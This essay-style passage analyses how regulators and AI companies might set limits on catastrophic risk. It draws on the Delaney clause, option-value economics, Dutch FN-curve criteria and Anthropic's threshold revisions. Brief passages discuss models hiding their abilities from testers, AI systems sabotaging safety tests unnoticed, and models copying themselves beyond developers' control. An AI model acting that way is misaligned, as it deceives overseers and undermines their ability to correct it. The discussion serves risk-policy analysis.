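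Norton and colleagues found that participants justified such choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Each justification sounded respectable, since experience is useful in construction. The researchers could detect the bias only because they had switched the candidates' genders between groups while keeping the qualifications the same. Nobody can run that experiment on an AI company, but the generality test is a close substitute because it shows whether the company accepts the same reason when it leads to an inconvenient limit.

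Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found a similar pattern in three studies. In the first, participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated whichever qualifications the man had as more important for the job, though they didn't see the man and the woman as having different strengths. In a later study, participants who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender didn't discriminate.

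The hiring result did not replicate. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues noted in *Creative destruction in science* (2020) that the original samples were small, and ran a larger study using materials from the police chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Men slightly favoured the female candidates, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and women had no consistent preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on which criteria people chose. Of the 194 other researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to discriminate against women.

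The replication still gives some support to the underlying idea. Participants who considered themselves especially objective chose criteria that suited the female candidates, as they would if they were still fitting criteria to a favourite but the favourite had changed. Tierney and colleagues suspect that many men had become familiar with such studies and wanted to avoid looking sexist. Their replication didn't include the experiment on committing to criteria in advance, so that finding wasn't retested.

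Better evidence for commitment comes from a different subject. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) showed people studies on whether young children do better at home or in day care. Some studies assigned children at random, and others matched similar children statistically. Participants tended to reject a study's method when the result contradicted what they already believed. Those who had judged the methods before seeing any results did not show this tendency, and they also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

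Tierney and colleagues used the same data to separate beliefs from wishes. Some participants used day care, or planned to, but believed home care was better for children. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favoured the evidence they hoped was true. In the larger sample, they favoured the evidence that matched their beliefs, even though it was unwelcome.

People usually worry that AI companies will reason towards the answer they want. Ebersole's data suggest another danger, that employees who sincerely believe their model is safe will find fault with any test that indicates otherwise. Removing their financial interest wouldn't fix this, and a regulator convinced that the model is dangerous could make the opposite mistake. Committing to criteria in advance would help with both. However, people in the experiments judged studies of day care, which is very different from setting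 a limit on catastrophic risk, so the results are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it would be inside a company.

### The Delaney clause

A rule can pass the timing test and still work badly. One example is the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958 as part of a law on food additives. It barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Scientists at the time couldn't say how much of a carcinogen was safe, which was a respectable reason for allowing none.

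The clause does badly on the size test. A limit that tolerates no expected harm has an infinite k, which no amount of scientific uncertainty implies. In practice the limit depended on what laboratories could detect. Chemists in the 1950s could detect many substances at around one part per million, and by the 1980s they could often detect one part per billion. Congress hadn't changed the wording, but for some substances the clause had become about a thousand times stricter, so a trace that nobody would have noticed in 1958 could trigger a ban thirty years later.

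In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks when it approved two cosmetic dyes covered by a matching clause for colour additives. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, gave users at most a 1 in 19 billion lifetime chance of cancer. At that risk, if all 240 million Americans had used the dye, the chance of a single extra case would have been about 1 in 80. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no such exception. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about the 1958 clause in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), after the Environmental Protection Agency had permitted traces of four pesticides in processed food because the risk was negligible. Both courts left it to Congress to change the rule.

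The Delaney clause also failed to treat similar pesticide risks alike. The agency could weigh risks against benefits when it set limits for raw food, but the clause applied when a residue became more concentrated during processing. The same chemical could be legal on fresh tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste. The clause could also keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while a more dangerous old one stayed on the market.

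In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. The Food Quality Protection Act instead requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, and applies this standard to both raw and processed food. The act also adds a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, which the agency may change only if reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. Unlike the Delaney clause, this margin has a finite size and a condition for changing it.

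The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the process that caused the cancer doesn't occur in humans. The original reason for the clause was that nobody could estimate the risk of a small dose. That reason had become much weaker since 1958, but the clause didn't allow the FDA to take this into account.

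An AI limit could have the same flaw. Suppose a law barred models from giving any detectable help to someone building a biological weapon. A trial with 20 participants probably wouldn't detect an increase in their success rate from 10% to 15%, but a trial with 2,000 probably would. The law would become stricter whenever testers could afford a larger trial. A limit on the size of the increase would avoid this.

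### Who should set the limits?

In the Delaney cases, the agencies wanted to loosen a rule that only Congress could change. AI companies mostly write their own limits and can change them whenever they like. Norway's offshore oil regulations have similarly required each operator to set its own criteria for acceptable risk from major accidents. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, criticise this arrangement using expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. They conclude that if such criteria are used, the authorities should set them, as they do in the UK, because criteria written by industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

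For example, suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion and benefit its users by another $1 billion, but would cause $5 billion of expected harm. If the company expected to pay only $500 million of that through lawsuits and lost business, it would gain $1.5 billion while society as a whole lost $2 billion. A company acting in its own interest would choose a limit loose enough to permit the release, even if it estimated every number honestly.

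The bias probably differs between domains, which matters for k. A company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage costs its owners no more than one that does $500 billion. A company that considered only its owners' losses would count a tenth of the larger disaster's damage, which amounts to setting k at 0.1. Self-interest therefore makes limits loosest for the most severe harms. Executives also care about other things, including their own survival, so the real bias is probably smaller.

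Governments have their own interests, such as military advantage and economic growth, and they know less than the companies about what the models can do. They also borrow from the companies' policies when they write AI laws. It would make sense for public authorities to decide how much expected harm to tolerate and what k should be in each domain, since these are judgements about what society should accept. The companies could then propose the capability thresholds and tests that keep risk within those limits, subject to outside checks. Until authorities make these decisions, the timing and impartiality tests matter most for limits that companies write themselves.

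### Anthropic's new weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to include smaller disasters, but limited it to models that can replace scarce experts rather than just help a team. Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

This would be a good reason to change a capability threshold. If a shortage of experts prevents such weapons, a model's ability to replace experts is a better sign of danger than its ability to help generally. But the reason concerns the probability of harm, which the estimate of expected harm already includes. It therefore supports measuring the risk differently, not using a different k.

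The explanation is too short to pass the size test, because it doesn't show whether Anthropic meant to tighten or loosen the limit. Anthropic explained an April change to its threshold for automated research much better. Readers had been unsure whether AI had to double researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress, and Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi objects that the new weapons threshold is based only on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. For example, a model might help ordinary scientists succeed by a method that no leading specialist would have used. Anthropic could answer this by explaining why it considers such routes unlikely.

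More broadly, thezvi expects Anthropic and its competitors to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. The blogger thinks companies should sometimes loosen their rules when they have good evidence, but should require much stronger grounds than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. The blogger also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

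Anthropic's record gives some support to this concern. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must cover, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. It loosened the first rule just after failing to meet it and the second just before it took effect. Both changes may still have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities and insiders are very hard to stop.

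On impartiality, Anthropic has made outside scrutiny easier. It publishes marked-up versions that show most of its changes. In April 2026 it also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to request external reviews of its risk reports. According to thezvi, the Trust didn't request one for the August report, the first after the rewording.

The public explanation doesn't settle whether the new threshold is a rationalization. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing whether each model it had in May 2026 would have crossed the threshold under the old and new wordings. If none crossed the old threshold, the company didn't need the new wording to avoid extra safeguards for a model it already had. If one did, outsiders would know which model to examine and could judge whether crossing the old threshold was a false alarm.

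## Does irreversible harm justify a stricter limit?

Irreversibility is a common reason for stricter limits, and economists have worked out when it holds. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should decide whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody can undo the development and the land's future value is uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves too many irreversible projects because it treats the decision as now or never. A government that leaves the land alone can still build next year, when it may know more, and the value of keeping that choice open is called option value.

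### A two-period example

Suppose a company could deploy an AI model for two periods, with a benefit of 10 in each. The model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case deploying it also does harm of 60 per period. The company will learn whether the model is dangerous before the second period. On average, a period of deployment is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4.

If the company can withdraw the model, deploying now is worth 13. The company gets 4 in the first period. In the second, it has a 90% chance of getting another 10, and otherwise it withdraws the model because it is dangerous. Waiting is worth 9 because the company gives up the 4 from the first period. If the company can't withdraw the model, deploying is worth 4 in each period, or 8 in total. Waiting is still worth 9, so it is the better choice, even though the model is no more likely to be dangerous.

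Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the best average result of choosing before learning it. In the second period, a company that knows the truth gets 9 on average and a company that has to guess gets 4, so the option value is 5. If we ignore learning, deploying is worth 8 and waiting is worth 4. Adding the option value raises waiting to 9, which makes it the better choice. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It does require that the company will learn something and still be free to act on it.

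Now suppose the company can learn the truth only by deploying the model. Waiting is worth 4, because the company has to guess in the second period too. The company therefore has no reason to delay, even if it can't withdraw the model.

The same numbers give a value for k. A regulator who considered each period separately would allow deployment up to a 1 in 6 probability of danger, where the expected harm equals the benefit of 10. The table compares that limit with the highest probability at which deploying now is actually the best choice.

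| Can the company withdraw the model? | How does it learn the truth? | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Highest acceptable probability of danger | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | By waiting | 13 | 9 | 1 in 6 | 1 |
| No | By waiting | 8 | 9 | 1 in 11 | 1.8 |
| Yes | Only by deploying | 13 | 4 | 2 in 7 | 0.6 |
| No | Only by deploying | 8 | 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 |

Only one of the four cases supports a stricter limit. When the company learns by deploying and can stop, the limit should be looser, because the company can use what it learns during a risky first period.

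The size of k depends mainly on how long the harm would continue after people discovered it. If it would continue for N periods, and each period brings benefit b and possible harm d, then k = 1 + N × (1 − b/d). With one further period, k is 1.8, and with ten it is 9.3. When the harm is far larger than the benefit, k is close to 1 + N. If a company could discover the harm within a year, but the harm would continue for ten more, the company would need a k of at most 11.

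This k applies to a limit on expected harm per year. Such a limit can count every death in every year without distinguishing a model that the company could switch off from one that it couldn't. A regulator who instead caps total harm over the life of a decision already counts the extra years. In the example, a cap of 10 on total expected harm would allow a probability of 1 in 12 when the company can't withdraw the model, which is already slightly stricter than 1 in 11. Also applying a k of 1.8 would count the same harm twice.

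### Will waiting teach anyone anything?

If waiting has only some chance of revealing the truth, its value lies between 4 and 9. When the company can't withdraw the model, waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above 80%. A pause during which nobody studies the model would lose a period of benefits and gain nothing.

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about AI because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people become more confident the longer they go without a disaster, however widely they use AI. In its model, a sector of the economy should adopt AI only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is proportional to the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. If every sector could always switch back, each could adopt AI as soon as it was more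 productive than the old technology. Since some can't, gradual adoption is best, even for a planner indifferent to risk.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. This generally favours faster adoption, particularly when people can reverse it. Gans also assumes that the chance of discovery equals the share of full deployment. In that case, with the numbers above, a company that can't scale back should start at 90% of full scale, which is worth 8.05, barely more than the 8 from deploying fully. But if a release to 10% of users were enough to reveal the truth, starting at 10% would be worth 8.9.

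Each assumption suits some domains better than others. Researchers can test in controlled trials whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, so they don't need to wait for a real one. Cyberattacks are frequent and often small, so researchers can learn a lot about them from deployment. Loss of control is the hardest case. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a model able to distinguish tests from real use could hide its abilities from the people testing it. Developers might then miss the danger in laboratory tests and discover it too late, after deployment.

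Researchers may also learn more from a pause at one time than at another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing development early for safety research with pausing later. An early pause protects more later models, but its lessons may not apply to much stronger systems. If half the knowledge still applies after each step up in ability, only a quarter applies after two steps. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. Pausing early is best when research is equally productive throughout and its lessons carry over fully. Otherwise, a later pause can be better, even though it leaves earlier models less protected.

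### Choosing how much risk to take

The company in the example either deploys or doesn't. When people can choose how much risk to take, the prospect of learning can lead them to take more risk or less, since someone who expects a timely warning can take more risk now and cut back later. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a sufficient condition for learning to favour caution. If the prospect of news, whether good or bad, lowers on average the future value of taking slightly more risk today, people should take less risk now.

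*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning more later favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. But it finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how harmful it is. They found that this scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For a person with utility function u, absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′) measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence (−u‴/u″) measures how much they save in response to uncertainty.

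In a common family of utility functions, a single number γ measures risk aversion. At a level of consumption c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence exceeds twice the absolute risk aversion, as the condition requires, only when γ is below 1. Many economists use values of 1 or more. At γ = 2, prudence is 3/c and twice the absolute risk aversion is 4/c, so the prospect of learning gives no reason for earlier prevention.

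The option-value argument is therefore stronger for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a model, than for decisions about how quickly to expand its use.

### Restrictions can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every choice rules something out, including the choice to restrict. If a regulator delays a model that would have helped doctors, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that policy costs can also be irreversible when the money goes to equipment with only one use. The usual example is a fishing fleet.

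The two-period example already accounts for part of this objection, because a company that waits loses a benefit of 10 for good. But it assumes that a temporary restriction will end once the model proves safe. If there were more than a 1 in 9 chance that the restriction became permanent, waiting would be worth less than the 8 expected from deploying, and the company should deploy. A chance that high is plausible, since the Delaney clause has outlived much of the original reason for it.

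Waiting also has benefits and drawbacks unrelated to learning. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a delay in publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Selected defenders get access during the delay, but harm can also accumulate before publication, and each year of delay carries a penalty. The chance that the defenders have adopted the AI model after τ years is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is their adoption rate. If μ is 1, the chance is 39% after six months and 86% after two years, so the first months of delay help defenders most.

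Under Sunstein's objection, a regulator can't justify a restriction just by calling a harm irreversible. The regulator has to compare what people would lose permanently under each choice, and those losses may be very unequal. For example, going without a useful model for a year usually does less harm than living for ten years with a dangerous model that nobody can switch off.

### Harm that nobody can repair

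People use "irreversible" to describe a harm, the decision that led to it or people's ability to respond. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) opens by stating that some uses of AI are unacceptable everywhere because they pose "large-scale, irreversible societal harms". The report covers cyberattacks as well as weapons and loss of control, and The Future Society helped launch a campaign for international red lines. If a red line allows no risk at all, it matters a great deal which meaning of "irreversible" applies.

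"Irreversible" most often describes harm that nobody can repair. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) argues that such harm is ethically worse because it rules out repair or compensation. The taxonomy ranks environmental harm as the most irreversible kind because environmental harm includes extinction and the collapse of ecosystems.

Death is also irreversible, but equally so in every domain, whether the cause is a pathogen or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a regulator measures severity in deaths, the estimate already includes this permanence, and a higher k would count it twice.

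Whether people can repair a harm affects its severity, H. Engineers can restore a power grid, so H should cover the outage and the repairs, not the permanent loss of the grid. A count of deaths would miss the extinction of a species, and counting only people alive today would miss the future generations that human extinction would prevent. A regulator who cares about these losses should include them in H.

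Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety "the more consequential and irreversible the type of harm", and say that this applies more to deaths than to injuries. The advice makes sense for a regulator who would otherwise set the same limit for 100 deaths as for 100 injuries, but a measure of expected harm should already give a death more weight. The advice is also no reason to treat the domains differently, since disasters in all of them can kill, and it doesn't specify how large the extra margin should be. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be immediate or "irremediable" also concerns whether the harm can be repaired.

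### Decisions that nobody can withdraw

A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut off access within hours, but once it has published the weights, it can't delete other people's copies. Raman and colleagues make this distinction and recommend a wider margin of safety for models whose weights a company intends to publish. The two-period example gave a k of 1.8 for this situation, provided that people would learn something by waiting.

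The problem depends more on how a company releases a model than on the domain. Published or stolen weights could help both biological and cyber attackers. The domain affects how long a mistake would last. Suppose regulators could learn within a year whether a model was dangerous. Published weights might then help cyberattackers for one more year, until defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find, but help biological attackers for five more years. If the possible harm were far larger than the benefit, k would be about 2 for cyber and 6 for biology. For a model that stayed on the company's computers, k would be closer to 1, but still above it, because the company can't take back what users have already learned, such as a method for making a toxin.

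A company can often avoid the choice between publishing a model's weights now and waiting. It can host the model first, study how people use it, and publish the weights later if the model seems safe. In the example, this would be worth 13 if hosting brought the same benefits as publishing and fully revealed whether publishing was safe, compared with 8 for publishing immediately and 9 for waiting. In practice, hosting reveals less, because attackers who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

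Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk without mentioning irreversibility. Their definition includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and unwelcome changes to social values. They do use the phrase "severe or irreversible harm" when discussing economic disruption, but their concern there is that automation could suddenly displace many workers, not that model weights can't be recalled once released.

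Their proposed limits don't fully reflect their best argument for strictness. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They say a margin of safety is especially important for published weights, but they set the same figure for hosted models.

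The 25-point limit may not be very strict either. In the earlier example of a biological attack, a limit of 100 expected deaths a year allowed a model to add only one percentage point to the attackers' chance of success. By that standard, it is 25 times too lax, although a 25-point increase at one stage may raise the overall chance of success by less.

### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

After a pandemic or a major cyberattack, people can usually still develop vaccines, repair computers and change the rules that failed. Loss of control could take away their ability to recover in these ways. A cyberattack might also take it away by disabling the systems that monitor other AI models, but the harm would then come partly through loss of control.

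An estimate that counts only the immediate deaths misses this loss. Suppose a loss of control did immediate harm of 60 and also left people unable to learn from or reverse twelve later decisions like the one in the two-period example. Each decision would be worth 8 instead of 13, so people would lose another 60. The full harm would be 120, so a limit based on the immediate harm alone would need a k of 2. The number twelve is arbitrary, but we can ask anyone proposing a larger k how many later decisions they have in mind and how much each one matters.

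The adjustment is largest when people survive but can no longer correct the systems they depend on. It is smallest if everyone dies, because H would then already include every living person and nobody would be left to make the later decisions.

Anthropic uses "irreversibly" in this sense in its threshold for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe "irreversibly" more likely, which it says "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. A developer that notices the sabotage can repeat a corrupted safety test or retrain a model that an earlier system tampered with, but sabotage that nobody notices keeps adding to the danger.

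Suppose sabotage raises the yearly probability of catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%. If the developer discovers and repairs it after a year, the sabotage has added half a percentage point to the total risk. If nobody notices for ten years, it has added about 4.5 points, or nine times as much. A regulator whose estimate covered only the first year would need a k of about 9 to account for all ten. If the estimate already covered the whole decade, the regulator would need no adjustment.

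Detecting sabotage doesn't always let a developer repair it, since the system may already have copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control. But for sabotage the developer could still repair, the right k depends on how good the monitoring is. If monitoring reliably exposed sabotage within a year, a limit based on a one-year estimate would need a k of about 1.

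## Should one large disaster count for more than many small ones?

Under the equal rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 people counts the same as one certain death. Catastrophe aversion is the view that the 1 in 1,000 chance is worse, because an event that kills many people at once does more harm than the same number of separate deaths. Some safety regulators have set limits that reflect this view, so we can calculate the k they chose.

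### How regulators draw the line

Engineers describe the danger from a chemical plant or a dam with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. For each number of deaths n, the curve gives the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and ask that the plant's curve stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the general formula for such a line:

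yearly probability of n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

C is the probability allowed for an accident with at least one death, and α is the steepness of the line when both axes are logarithmic. When α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely. The tolerated expected deaths are then the same for accidents of every size, so k is always 1. When α is 2, the larger accident has to be 100 times less likely. In general, k is m^(α − 1) for an accident that kills m times as many people.

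The Dutch criterion for major industrial hazards has a C of 1 in 1,000 and a slope of 2. The table shows what it allows for plants that could each have only one size of accident.

| Deaths | Highest yearly probability | Tolerated expected deaths a year | k, compared with 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 100 |

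One derivation of the slope comes from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences. It proposed capping the sum of the expected number of deaths and three times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. For a rare accident that kills n people with probability p, the standard deviation is about n√p, which is far larger than the expected number, np. The cap therefore mostly restricts n√p, so p has to fall with the square of n. The slope of 2 follows from the choice of the standard deviation, and the derivation doesn't show that society loses 100 times as much per death when 1,000 people die together as when ten do.

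Regulators' limits for a 1,000-death accident differ by several orders of magnitude. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. If that limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of 1), it becomes 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, 10,000 times the Dutch figure. The British figure is an outer limit, however, and operators have to reduce risks further where they reasonably can. Even the Dutch committee's own formula, in a worked example from TU Delft, would allow a 1,000-death flood in a single protected area a probability of about 1 in 9 million, more than 100 times the Dutch industrial limit for a chemical plant.

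The Dutch approach also does poorly on the generality test. *How safe is safe enough?* notes that the industrial criterion penalises large death tolls, but the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences value every death equally. A flood can kill thousands of people at once, so a government that believed large accidents were worse in themselves should have applied that belief to floods too.

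The industrial line was a reference value that left municipalities some discretion, not a hard legal limit, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials. An evaluation had found that FN curves didn't match the way administrators and citizens think about danger. The Netherlands therefore replaced the test with "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The new law took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the Gemeenteblad (2026), the Dutch municipal gazette. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* still provides for a reference value under the new law. The reform was meant to get people to discuss safety earlier in planning, so it isn't evidence that the slope was wrong.

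### The case for catastrophe aversion

The US President and Vice President don't travel together. If each flight has the same small chance of crashing, flying separately nearly eliminates the chance that the country loses both leaders at once. It also makes it more likely that at least one of them dies, while the expected number of deaths stays the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use this example to define catastrophe aversion as a preference, when two distributions of deaths have the same average, for the one that is less spread out.

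The argument also applies to the institutions and communities that people depend on to recover. A hospital that loses 1% of its nurses every year for ten years can recruit and train replacements. If it loses 10% in a month, it may have to close wards, and patients will die of conditions unrelated to the disaster. If a town loses most of its adults, few people are left to rebuild it.

Sunstein makes a similar argument about much larger numbers. He compares losing 200 people for certain with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. The expected deaths are the same, but he would prioritize preventing the larger disaster, because he thinks losing 200 million people would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200.

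Grouping deaths together can also reduce the harm to survivors. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or apart, but if they all take the same plane, it is very unlikely that any of them will have to mourn the others. The reason for families to travel together and leaders to travel apart is the effect on the people left behind, not the number killed.

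### The case against

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) considers a regulator who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and, other things equal, prefers to spread risk evenly across people. Suppose there are two people, A and B. Under the first policy, A will certainly die and B is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance that neither dies and a 25% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies. The regulator prefers the second because it spreads the risk evenly, even though it is the only policy that could kill both people.

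Both policies include at least a 50% chance of exactly one death. If we remove that shared part, the regulator must prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Keeney proved that any regulator who values fairness in this way must prefer such gambles, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, in which a common cause kills many people. For example, two people might face a coin toss that either kills both or spares both, or one that kills exactly one of them. Each person's risk is 50% either way, so fairness in the distribution of risk gives no reason to prefer the toss that could kill both. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might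 still prefer it, because the two would share the same fate. Keeney's result is therefore a good objection to sacrificing a few people to avoid a small chance of many deaths, but a weak one to preventing failures from happening all at once.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) raises a separate objection to the limit lines, arguing that they lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The test depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by most. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of n or more deaths is 1/n. A plant with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing exactly 100 people just meets this limit, with one expected death a year. A plant whose curve follows the line from 1 death to 100 also just meets it, with about 5.2 expected deaths a year.

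Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show the inconsistency with two systems. One has an accident that kills ten people with a yearly frequency of 0.1, and the other has an accident that kills 100 with a yearly frequency of 0.01. Each just meets the line 1/n, which limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. Assessed together, the systems are allowed the sum of their limits, 2/n. Their combined frequency of accidents that kill at least ten people is 0.11, only 55% of the 0.2 allowed, so the pair looks comfortably safe even though each system is barely tolerable on its own. If the frequency of the ten-death accident rose to 0.15, the first system would fail on its own, but the pair would still pass.

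This happens even with a slope of 1, so the flaw is in using a line at all. Evans and Verlander would instead weight each possible accident by how bad it is, multiply by its probability and add up the results. A catastrophe-averse regulator could still use their method by giving large accidents extra weight, but would have to say how much extra and why.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, doubt that any such weight should depend on the number of deaths alone. A common proposal made the social cost of an accident proportional to N^α, where N is the number killed and α is above 1. They found too little justification for this, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, so a formula based on N would have given it a social cost of zero,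 yet it changed the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and his colleagues prefer to model an accident's consequences, which means including knock-on effects in severity, H.

### What people say they prefer

If the public wanted a steep line, a regulator might have a democratic reason to set one, even if large disasters caused no knock-on harm. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total.

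In most surveys, people do not treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total harm. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show people avoiding it, and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people's views on London Underground safety, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to direct a safety budget, 23% chose to prevent large accidents.

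Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents gives a rough value for k. People's choices implied that the harm from an accident grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. By that measure, an accident that killed 100 people would count for about as much as 48 accidents that each killed one person, so k would be about 0.5.

The three results in favour of catastrophe aversion have weaknesses. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested Keeney's choice directly. Of their 118 participants, 100 would rather sacrifice one unidentified member of a group of 100 to save the other 99 than expose each member to an independent 1% risk of death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the test, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. A French study found strong aversion among 22 senior public administrators, but they were responsible for local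 safety and may have been thinking about their jobs. The third study concerned nuclear power, where dread may have affected the answers as much as the number of deaths did.

Some of the evidence on the other side is no better. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving it all to the northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Both plans had ten expected deaths, and 52 of 53 people chose equal doses. Equal doses are technically the more catastrophic option because they increase the spread in the number of deaths, but the increase is so small that the answers show a preference for fairness and very little about how people view catastrophes.

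Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the options described lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, but only 22% did when the same options described deaths. In a later version that mentioned both, 43% chose the certain outcome.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Thirty deaths on the Underground wouldn't stop London from functioning, so the answers can't show how people would judge a disaster that did stop a city from functioning. They do show that regulators can't assume public support for a steep line.

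### Three AI disasters

Applied to AI, the Dutch slope would set an extremely strict limit on the largest disasters. The illustrative limits at the start tolerated a yearly probability of 0.1 for a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people and 1 in 100,000 for a biological attack that kills 10 million. The biological attack kills 10,000 times as many people, so a slope of 2 would set its k at 10,000 and cut its tolerated probability to 1 in a billion.

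Knock-on deaths couldn't justify that number, because they would have to bring the total to 100 billion, more than 12 times the world's population. Even if every such pandemic went on to kill everyone alive, k would be 800. A more plausible estimate might add 5 million deaths from overwhelmed hospitals and interrupted supplies of food and medicine. Suppose there was also a 1% chance that governments collapsed and another billion people died, which adds 10 million expected deaths. H would then be 25 million instead of 10 million, and the tolerated probability would fall to 1 in 250,000. A regulator would need a k of 2.5 to reach that limit only if H had left out the knock-on deaths.

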